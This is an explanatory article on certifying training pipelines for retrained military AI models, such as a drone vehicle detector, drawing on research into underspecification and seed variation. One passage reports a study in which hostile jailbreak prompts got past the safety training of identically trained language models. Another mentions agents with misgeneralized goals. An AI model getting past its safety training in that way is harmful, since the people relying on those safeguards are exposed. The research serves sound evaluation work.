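# Can certifying a training process guarantee how retrained military AI models behave?

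## What it would mean to certify a training process

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behavior from examples, and the resulting program is called a model. Armed forces use models to find objects in images and to sort intelligence reports, and they replace these models often because the conditions of use keep changing. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) defines certification as written assurance from a third party that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Certification is easiest to apply to things that change slowly, and harder to apply when there is a new model every week. One alternative is to certify the procedure that makes the models once, and then field whatever it produces. However, the same procedure, run twice on the same data, can produce models that behave differently.

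### A model that finds vehicles in drone video

A military AI model might receive frames of drone video and label each vehicle as a truck, tank, ambulance or private car. An algorithm derives the rules for labeling from data, whereas in ordinary software a programmer would write them. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out that the result is essentially a black box to the people who must test it. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights. Training begins with random weights, runs small batches of labeled frames through the model, and after each batch shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The training pipeline is the full procedure that turns data into a trained model: the code, the settings, the selection of data and the final checks. Plenty of data is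 available for such a pipeline. For example, the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

Before they field the model, the engineers score it on labeled frames that they kept out of training. This is an in-distribution test, because the test frames come from the same source as the training frames. If the model labels 98 percent of the vehicles correctly, but all the footage came from sunny farmland in July, the score measures its accuracy only in those conditions. Snow or a new drone camera would change the footage. Any such difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish data drift, where the inputs themselves change (snow on the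 ground), from concept drift, where the link between input and correct label changes. For example, a pickup that a farmer drove in May may carry a mortar in October. They call concept drift harder to detect because the inputs can look much the same, as the pickup does from above.

Models are retrained because of shift. Retraining means running the pipeline again, on the same or updated data, to produce a new model that replaces the old one. In the example, the pipeline runs every Sunday night on all the footage gathered so far, and the drones carry the new model on Monday. Automated retraining takes little effort, but Brower-Sinning warns in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* that the usual tools refit the old model to the new data without diagnosing why it was failing. This approach assumes that new data should be treated the same way as the original data and that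 the original settings are still suitable. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, so Monday's model may not perform well.

### Approving the model or approving the process

In per-model testing, engineers freeze the weights, test the resulting file, and field that same file, so whatever the tests showed about the model is still true once it is fielded. Pipeline certification moves the approval one step earlier. An authority examines the training pipeline, and that examination is the basis for fielding the models the pipeline later produces.

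The idea is familiar in other fields of engineering. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes property-based certification, in which the applicant demonstrates that a product has a set of required properties, from process-based certification, in which completing a prescribed development process counts as the assurance. It notes that most current standards are process-based. Under such a standard, however, the developer completes the process, including its tests, for a particular product, and the approval covers only that product. Pipeline certification, as used here, extends the approval to models that do not exist yet. The scheme that Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) propose in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* would not allow this, because certifiers would have to verify the training data, the training process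 and the model together, and a weekly retraining replaces both the data and the model.

Certifying the training process is attractive because it promises to be faster than testing every new model. Suppose a full test campaign for the vehicle model takes six weeks, with flights in several kinds of weather and people checking every label. By the end, the pipeline has produced six newer models and the tested one is no longer in use. Even for ordinary software, many US defense agencies name the authorization to operate as the longest step in development and deployment, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds to the time pressure. It calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release and lists test and certification among the possible "blockers" that a monthly board should remove, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's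 Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Department of Defense's test guidebook (2025) acknowledges that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests.

### Why the same idea suits ordinary software

The Pentagon already approves processes for conventional code. Under a continuous authorization to operate, assessors examine a software factory, meaning an organization that builds and releases software on a shared platform. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* covers the factory's processes, its teams' skills and the platform. Once approved, the factory can release updates without waiting for a new authorization each time. Under a Department of Defense memo (2022), the approval has no expiry date as long as the factory maintains the required risk posture, though monitoring continues and the chief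 information security officer can revoke it. The approval concerns cybersecurity, so in the drone example it would give some confidence that nobody had tampered with the pipeline, but it would not address whether the model can find a truck in snow.

Trusting a process is reasonable for conventional software. A compiler translates source code into a working program, and with care the translation can be repeated exactly. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. Test results for one copy then hold for every rebuilt copy, because the copies are identical. When programmers change the source, a reviewer can read the changed lines.

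Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, finds that training code does not determine a model the way source code determines a compiled program. The model also depends on the dataset, the settings, the software libraries and compiler version, the type of processor, and the random numbers drawn during the run, which depend on how the work was scheduled across machines as well as on any seed. An outsider who has only some of these cannot rebuild the model, or even check that a given set of weights came from the declared procedure. Reviewers also cannot assess an update by reading the changed lines, as they can with source code, because models retrained a week apart differ in nearly all their weights and no reviewer can tell from the numbers what the difference will do.

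### Three things a certificate could claim

Some notation helps here. Write a trained model as

f = A(D, r)

where A is the pipeline, D is the training data, and r stands for everything random in the run. Let Q be the conditions in which the model will work, such as winter. Let err(f, Q) be the share of vehicles that model f gets wrong in those conditions, and let t be the highest error rate the user will accept. For a given D, an authority that certifies A could mean any of the following.

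- Every model is acceptable: err(A(D, r), Q) is at most t for every possible r.
- At least a share 1 - e of models is acceptable: for an r drawn at random, err(A(D, r), Q) is at most t with probability 1 - e or more.
- The models are acceptable on average: the mean of err(A(D, r), Q) over all r is at most t.

The claim about every model implies the other two, and it is what people are likely to understand when told that a process is certified. The claim about a share allows some models to be unacceptable and sets no limit on how bad they are. With e at 5 percent and a new model each week, it allows for two or three unacceptable models a year, and if the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 93 percent. The claim about the average can hold even when one model is much worse than the rest. If nine models have an error rate of 2 percent and a tenth has a rate of 32 percent,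 the average is 5 percent, but the unit that receives the tenth model still faces the 32 percent rate.

Testing one model in-distribution establishes none of these claims for shifted conditions. In sunny July footage every vehicle casts a sharp shadow, so a model can learn to recognize trucks by their shape or by their shadow. Suppose a shape model g and a shadow model h both score 98 percent on held-out July frames, but under a gray winter sky g drops to 95 percent and h to 60. One pipeline always returns g, another always returns h, and a third returns either, depending on r. With t at 10 percent, all three claims hold for the first pipeline and all three fail for the other two. Engineers who train one model with any of these pipelines and test it on July frames will see 98 percent. More July frames would make that estimate more precise, but would not show which pipeline produced the model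 or whether the model is fit for winter.

A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in-distribution but differ elsewhere. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports this problem in working image, language and medical pipelines. Models from the same pipeline usually get similar in-distribution scores, but this is weak evidence that they behave the same way. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained hundreds of small image classifiers by one recipe. Accuracy was around 90 percent, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point, yet pairs of these models gave different answers on more than 10 percent of the test images.

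### What changes between one Monday and the next

A retrained model can differ from the previous one for four reasons: the random seed, hardware nondeterminism, new data, and changes to code or settings. These need different remedies, and experiments rarely cover all four.

The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training. Those choices include the starting weights, the order of the training data, random alterations of the training images such as flips and crops, and dropout, which switches off parts of the model at random. Summers and Dinneen gave each kind of choice its own seed, varied one seed at a time, and trained 100 models for each kind they tested. The amount of disagreement between models hardly depended on which kind they varied. Models disagreed on 10.7 percent of test images when only the starting weights varied, and on 10.6 percent when only the data order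 varied.

Fixing the random seed does not remove hardware nondeterminism. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of adding, and a graphics processor (GPU) adds in whatever order its parallel threads finish. In one check by Summers and Dinneen, the effect on a single operation was 0.003 percent. Over a whole training run, it produced models that disagreed on 10.5 percent of images, as much as models trained from different starting weights. To find out why, they changed one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent and trained again with everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies were more than 10 percentage points apart. By the end of training the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 percent, but models from repeated runs of this kind disagreed with each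 other about as much as models trained with new seeds.

Large language models show the same thing. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the initial training of a one-billion-parameter model from its original seed, on the same hardware. They then gave both copies the same safety training and recorded which of 3,212 hostile prompts got past it. The two copies' patterns of failure correlated at 0.851, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models that shared a single initial training run correlated at 0.985, and models from different seeds at 0.814, so reusing a recorded seed made the failures only slightly more alike.

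Engineers can remove hardware nondeterminism if they accept slower training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two goals that people often confuse. Determinism means a computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, and reproducibility means it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. They trained a reproducible language model by forcing every sum into a fixed order and computing each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can now replay a step of that run on an ordinary computer and compare the bits. Determinism on one kind of machine is spreading faster than reproducibility. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut throughput by up to 37.9 percent, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system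 of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. For small models the slowdown can be trivial. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) puts it at about 1 percent of training time with a custom routine.

This gives a certifier proof that a fielded model came from the declared pipeline and data. It does not predict how the next model will behave, because next Sunday the training data D will be different. If changing one bit is enough to send training down another path, so is a week of new footage, and reusing the old seed will not keep the new model close to the old one. Ahmed (2023), in *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, fixed the seed, varied the training data, and still saw performance vary widely for every algorithm. In practice, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn testers, a retrained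 model with a higher overall score can get cases wrong that its predecessor got right, even though the source code is unchanged. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a paper on aviation, distinguishes model robustness, which is about how the output of f changes when its input changes slightly, from algorithm robustness, which is about how f changes when the training data change. Tests of a frozen model can measure model robustness, but a pipeline certificate also depends on algorithm robustness.

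Changing the code or settings, for example by upgrading a library or adding a label for a new type of vehicle, turns A into a different pipeline. Good practice makes such changes more frequent, because Brower-Sinning proposes replacing blind refitting with an analysis of why the old model failed, then choosing the data and settings accordingly. Unless the certified pipeline includes the rules for those choices, people make the choices afresh each time and the certificate covers a pipeline that no longer exists.

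Most experiments on variation between models hold A and D fixed and train repeatedly with new values of r. This isolates the effect of the seed and hardware nondeterminism, so when such models diverge in snow, the data cannot be the reason. Fielded retraining nearly always adds new data as well. The new data may make successive models differ more, or it may make them differ less, since a model that relies on shadows will start to fail the in-distribution test once winter footage enters the training set. The fixed-data experiments therefore measure how much the drone model could change in a week when A and D stay the same, not how much it will change from week to week in the field. The effect of new data is harder to measure because a laboratory cannot sample next month's footage the way it samples seeds. That footage depends on the weather and on what the enemy does.

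## Image, medical and language models trained identically

Most discussion of underspecification goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2022). They retrained models for photographs, medical scans, text, hospital records and genetic data, changing little besides the random seed, and compared how the resulting models behaved under distribution shift. Before the experiments, they work through an epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers instead of a neural network's millions, which makes it possible to see exactly what the training data leave open.

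### Two epidemic forecasts that fit the same data

The epidemic model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered shares, written s, i and h. Its two adjustable numbers are b, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious (in this example, D does not refer to training data). New infections add b·s·i to the infected share per day and recoveries subtract i/D, so that share grows at a relative rate of b·s - 1/D per day.

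In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the growth rate is b - 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, not b and D separately. Suppose one model has b = 0.2 and D = 10, a long illness that spreads slowly, and another has b = 0.6 and D = 2, a short illness that spreads fast. Both have a growth rate of 0.1 per day (0.2 - 1/10 and 0.6 - 1/2). If 100 people in a city of 10 million are infected at the start, both models predict about 2,000 infected on day 30. They would get the same score on an in-distribution test, which uses days held out from the same month.

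The forecasts separate at the peak. Infections stop growing when b·s = 1/D, which happens when s has fallen to 1/R, where R = bD is the number of people whom one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. The recovered share at that moment follows from comparing two speeds: s falls at b·s·i while h rises at i/D, so each small rise in h lowers s by R·s times as much. This gives s = exp(-R·h), and at the peak h = (ln R)/R. Everyone who is neither susceptible nor recovered is infected, so

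peak infected share = 1 - 1/R - (ln R)/R = 1 - (1 + ln R)/R.

*On COVID-19 Modelling* derives the formula in this way, and *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* gives the same result. For the long illness, R is 2 and about 15 percent of the population is ill at the peak. For the short illness, R is 1.2 and the peak is about 1.5 percent. In the city of 10 million, those peaks are 1.5 million and 150,000 people ill at once.

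D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small adjustment that trains a neural network. The forecast varied with the starting value of D. The data gave no reason to prefer one starting value to another, so the predicted severity of the epidemic depended on an arbitrary choice.

More data from the first month would have given a more precise value for b - 1/D but left the peak just as uncertain. Later data would help because the two growth rates would then differ. Once 5 percent of the city has caught the disease, s is 0.95, and the growth rates are 0.09 for the long illness and 0.07 for the short one. Doctors can also determine D directly by observing how long patients stay infectious. With a neural network, nobody can write down which combinations of weights the data leave undetermined, so the only practical way to find out is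 to train the network several times and compare the results.

### Retraining with new seeds

In each experiment, the researchers run a pipeline repeatedly and change only something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the models score about equally on an in-distribution test, then run stress tests, which are built to show behavior that the in-distribution test does not measure. If the scores vary much more on a stress test than on the in-distribution test, the pipeline does not determine the behavior being tested.

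D'Amour and colleagues use several kinds of stress test. Some score the models on data that differs from the training data, which for the drone model in the earlier example could mean frames filmed in snow. Some score subgroups separately, such as ambulances alone, because a good overall average can hide a bad result on a rare vehicle. Others change one feature of an input, such as the color of a truck, and check whether the output stays the same, in this case "truck".

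A bad result on a stress test can have two causes, and the difference matters for certification. One is a shared defect. Suppose every ambulance in the training footage drives on a paved road. A model that uses the road as a clue will score higher in-distribution than one that ignores it, so training pushes every model toward using the road, whatever the seed. All of them fail when an ambulance crosses a field. The other is variation between models. If shape and shadow predict the label equally well in July, training favors neither, and the seed determines which one a given model uses.

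Testers can find a shared defect by stress-testing any single model, and the result will hold for that model's successors until someone changes the data or the pipeline. Variation between models is harder to catch, because the one model they test may happen to be a good one. But variation also means that the pipeline can already produce good models, so a suitable test could pick them out, which is impossible when every model has the defect. Real failures usually involve both. The average loss across seeds roughly measures the shared defect, and the spread around that average measures the variation.

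### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The models correctly classified an average of 75.9 percent of held-out ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the models on ImageNet-C, a version of the test photographs with artificial damage such as blur and changes in contrast. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of such models would score between 15 and 24.5 percent.

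Pixelation lowered the models' accuracy by 56 points on average, while the seed changed it by only a few points, so most of the failure was common to all the models. Testing any one of the 50 on pixelated photographs would have shown that the pipeline was unfit for such images, and a user who needs 90 percent accuracy would reject them all. The result still matters for certification because the spread between seeds was 24 times as large as on the in-distribution test. If a user's threshold falls inside such a spread, the seed determines whether a model passes.

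Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not have solved the problem, because accuracy on clean photographs correlated only weakly with accuracy on pixelated ones. Performance on one stress test also did not reliably predict performance on another. D'Amour and Heller follow a single model through tests of pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness, and its rank among the 50 models changes from test to test. For the drone model, a good result in fog would be poor evidence of how it performs when the camera shakes.

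The 50 models also differed in which photographs they got wrong. On average, a pair of them gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and to 51 percent of those in ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, since two models that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. Still, soldiers who have learned which vehicles the current model tends to confuse may have to learn again after the next retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

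D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether larger models with more training data behave more uniformly. They used BiT, a family of image models first trained on up to 300 million images, and varied only the seed of fine-tuning, the final stage in which an already trained model learns a specific task. The results were similar, with almost the same scores on ordinary photographs and more varied scores on damaged ones. Because these models shared their first and much longer training stage, the test could not measure how much they would have differed if that stage had been repeated as well.

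### A camera missing from the training data

In the experiment closest to a military case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The models had different seeds, and their training photographs came from several types of camera. The researchers then stress-tested the models on photographs from a camera type left out of the training data. Armed forces face the same situation when they mount a new sensor on an old drone, because the objects on the ground are the same but the images of them differ in color, sharpness and noise.

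The ten models varied more on the unseen camera than their in-distribution scores would suggest. They also differed in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. D'Amour and colleagues compare two models whose calibration was nearly identical on every camera type in the training data but clearly different on the new one. This would matter in the field even if accuracy did not drop. Suppose the drone software sends a frame to a human analyst whenever the model's confidence is below 80 percent. After retraining, the same 80 percent could correspond to a different error rate on the new sensor, even though nobody had changed the rule.

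Ten models are enough to show that variation exists but not to measure it well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about 30 percent smaller or 80 percent larger than the one calculated from ten models. Retinal imaging is also an imperfect parallel for military sensors, because patients don't try to deceive the model, while an enemy who learns which features a model relies on can paint, cover or move vehicles accordingly.

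Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a small image network to grade retinopathy on five levels, using APTOS, a public collection of photographs from many clinics and cameras, and then repeated the training with three more seeds. They measured agreement with the reference grades by a kappa score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The four models averaged 0.882 (standard deviation 0.009) on held-out APTOS photographs and 0.410 (standard deviation 0.057) on Messidor-2, a separate collection of 1,744 photographs taken with a different camera.

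In Messidor-2, 457 photographs showed disease serious enough for referral to a specialist. The worst of the four models flagged 16 percent of them and the best flagged 35 percent, or roughly 73 against 160. The best model had flagged 92.7 percent of such cases on APTOS. All four models therefore had the same severe defect, and the seed also doubled the number of cases found. APTOS scores did not show which model would do better, since the best model on Messidor-2 had the lowest APTOS score of the four.

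The patients in this comparison differed as well as the camera, and the experts who graded the two collections may have applied different standards. Boumeshed and colleagues also found that how the images were prepared mattered as much as the seed. When they left out one contrast-enhancement step before running an already trained model on the new photographs, its kappa score fell by 0.129. A certificate limited to training would not cover a change like this in the software between the sensor and the model.

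D'Amour and colleagues ran a related test on models that recognize skin conditions from photographs. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for individual skin types varied more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the retinal models. Each skin-type group had fewer photographs than the full test set, so its scores would vary more by chance. Laypeople had also estimated the skin types from the photographs and may have made errors.

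In other medical tasks the effect of the seed is sometimes small. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports five runs of a model that outlines growths in the bowel. Its score for overlap with the correct outline, again out of 1, had a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.006 on images from familiar collections and 0.014 to 0.020 on images from new ones. Many users could accept this roughly threefold increase in variation, and would worry first about the average drop in score of roughly 0.15 or more on the new images. The size of the effect can even differ between two measurements on the same scans. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, which examines brain-tumor models on scans from Africa, reports that changing the seed shifted results for the tumor core by as much as replacing the whole system did. For the outline of the entire tumor,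 the effect of the seed was far smaller than the gap between the systems. Certifiers therefore cannot assume that seed variation measured on one task will be the same on another.

### Language models that read word order differently

The widest spread was among language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a Google language model that researchers commonly adapted to specific tasks, and fine-tuned the same pre-trained version 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

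On held-out examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Even a certifier who compared individual answers as well as scores would have found little cause for concern.

In the training data, a sentence built entirely from the words of another sentence usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. McCoy and colleagues' stress test used pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Since the answer is yes or no, guessing would score 50 percent.

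| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest of 100 models | Average | Highest of 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
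| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last row shows a defect that all the models shared. None scored above 4 percent on passive sentences, so testing any one of them would have exposed the problem. The other rows show large variation. On simple swaps of subject and object, one model got everything wrong and another got 66 percent right, although both had passed the ordinary test with nearly the same score. Even 66 percent is only modestly above guessing. The models behaved fairly consistently on five of the stress test's six main categories.

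McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different places that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents, such as the order of examples, decide which one a model reaches. Later analysis of the same 100 models supports this. Training can be pictured as a walk downhill through a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that the models that used grammar and the models that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of this landscape. If that is right, the models vary because they settled on different solutions, not because some trained a little longer or better than others, and a few more steps of the same training would be unlikely to move a model from one basin to the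 other.

All 100 models had started from the same pre-trained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if the pre-training were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT from five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task. The models differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation when interpreting a sentence, even though their ordinary test scores were close. The pre-training seed contributed to these differences, so a developer who repeats the same fine-tuning on a new version of a base model may get different behavior.

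The same study found similar effects in models trained on hospital records and on genetic data. Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus hospital operations. Genetic risk scores differed in how well they predicted risk in other patient populations. A military model that sorts intelligence reports could have the same weakness as the kidney models if it learned to rank reports by the office that filed them, because it would perform well only until the offices changed their routines.

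Models newer than BERT show the pattern as well. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model built on a language model with two billion parameters. They trained it on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, once with each of six random seeds. The share of words the six models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The model with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice. The effect was smaller in an eight-billion-parameter version trained with three seeds, where the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

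Ginjala and colleagues also compared this variation with the margin of error that researchers normally report. On another collection of recordings, the six models' error rates for Black speakers, the group they served worst, spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a single model was 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for differences between the models that the same pipeline can produce. A narrow interval for the tested model therefore doesn't give a certifier comparable assurance about the next one.

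### From ten or fifty models to a fielded pipeline

These experiments found underspecification in image classification, medical imaging, language and speech models, which makes it a reasonable worry for a model that finds vehicles in drone video. But none of them involved a military model, and they do not give a failure rate for such a model. To estimate one, an authority would have to choose the conditions of use Q and the highest acceptable error rate t, train many models with the pipeline in question, and count how many exceed t under Q. D'Amour and colleagues only wanted to know whether behavior that matters in use can depend on the seed, and training a handful of models is enough to find that out.

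Small samples are likely to miss rare failures. In *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a simple maze, then offered them a choice between objects that matched the original in color or in shape. Repeating exactly the same training could change which object an agent preferred, and some unusual preferences appeared in only about one agent in 500. At that rate, a sample of 50 models has a 90 percent chance of containing no such case, and a sample of ten has a 98 percent chance.

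Small studies can also overstate variation, because some of the spread between models' scores depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, compared with an estimated 0.21 for unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models. Later work has found many cases in which retrained models agree closely, while experiments from 2026 on safety-trained language models have found new differences.

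Ginjala and colleagues also offer some evidence on how new data change the effect of the seed. The effect grew by a factor of 1.37 when they expanded the training set from 100 to 460 hours with the same kind of clear speech. When they expanded it to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the effect shrank on most measures but didn't disappear. This fits the epidemic example, where more case counts from the first month left the peak as uncertain as before and later counts made it less uncertain.

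The final checks are part of the pipeline, so adding a stress test to them changes which models the pipeline can return. If the drone engineers add a winter test and discard every model that fails it, the pipeline can no longer return the shadow model, even though the training code is the same. D'Amour and Heller therefore recommend that developers specify stress tests for any pipeline meant for real use. They add that the tests will need regular revision because requirements and conditions of use keep changing.

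## When retrained models agree, and how to make them agree

The experiments described so far used tests chosen to reveal differences between retrained models. Researchers who measured ordinary performance instead have often found that retraining changes it very little. If that also holds for the vehicle model, an authority could test one Monday's model thoroughly and expect the next Monday's to perform much the same.

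### Lucky seeds and small test sets

For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The models averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on 10,000 test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half to check whether the best models were really better. Models in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage came from luck with particular images.

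The size of this luck can be calculated. Suppose retrained models get image i wrong with probability e_i, and an error on one image does not make an error on another more likely. The score on n images then has a variance of

(1/n²) × the sum of e_i(1 - e_i) over all n images.

For Jordan's classifier, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in the models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. For yes-or-no tasks, the variance due to luck is roughly err/(2n), where err is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. The scores of a detector with a 5 percent error rate, tested on 1,000 frames, would therefore vary between retrainings with a standard deviation of about half a point,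 even if every model were equally good. A certifier who sees the score fall by half a point after retraining has little reason to think the new model is worse.

This result depends on training the models fully. When Jordan stopped after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. A pipeline that cuts training short to meet a deadline could therefore produce models that differ in true accuracy.

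Distribution shift also increased the real differences between models, though not by much in absolute terms. Jordan trained 1,000 somewhat larger networks on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The spread on sketches was more than seven times as large, but about 95 percent of the models would still fall within half a point of the average, and few users would reject a model over half a point. The 50 ResNet models varied far more on pixelated photographs, so the result for sketches does not apply to every shift.

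### Fifty language models trained from scratch

Fully retraining a language model is expensive, and most studies repeat only the final stage. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty complete training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and grouped. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions and picked up grammatical information at about the same point in training.

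Two of the fifty runs were exceptions, both at the largest size. Their training error spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size.

Even models with similar scores often chose different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions had a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For a question with four options, each chosen about equally often, that means two models pick the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can only guess at.

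Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size for a finer comparison. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

KL(p, q) = the sum over all words w of p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w)).

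It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that after "The vehicle is a", one model gives "truck" 70 percent, "tank" 20 percent and "car" 10 percent, and another gives 50, 40 and 10. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0, or about 0.10. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of seeds and several thousand positions in a text, and found four phases of training:

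- **Uniform, up to about step 16.** Every model still gives all words nearly equal probability, so the divergence hardly changes.
- **Sharp convergence, steps 16 to 256.** The models learn how common each word is and become much more alike.
- **Sharp divergence, steps 256 to 2,000.** They begin to use the preceding words, and each does so differently. All of them keep getting better at predicting text while they grow apart.
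- **Slow reconvergence, from about step 2,000.** The models gradually become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest ones finish training about as far apart as they started.

Agreement also depended on the word. Models trained from different seeds converged on common words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than before training. They also diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. In intelligence reports, much of the important information is in rare nouns, such as the names of villages and weapons, and these have little weight in a measure of agreement averaged over all words.

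The trend with size is encouraging for large language models, although the largest model in these experiments had only 410 million parameters. The trend may be less helpful for the vehicle model if it has to be small enough to run on the drone's computer.

### Predicting accuracy under shift from ordinary scores

Retrained models would also be easier to certify if their in-distribution scores predicted their scores under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its in-distribution accuracy. After they rescaled both axes to stretch out values near 0 and 100 percent, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

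One of their tasks resembles a military one. The models classified land use and buildings in satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then were tested on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored on the region where they did worst. The line accounted for 98.4 percent of the variation in accuracy under shift (an R² of 0.984). For animal photographs from cameras in new locations, R² was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. With a fit as tight as the one for satellite images, a certifier could estimate the winter score from the July score.

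Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, models trained to detect tumors are tested on slides from a new hospital that stains and scans them differently. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged the scores of ten training runs for each kind of model, so the random seed was not the only cause.

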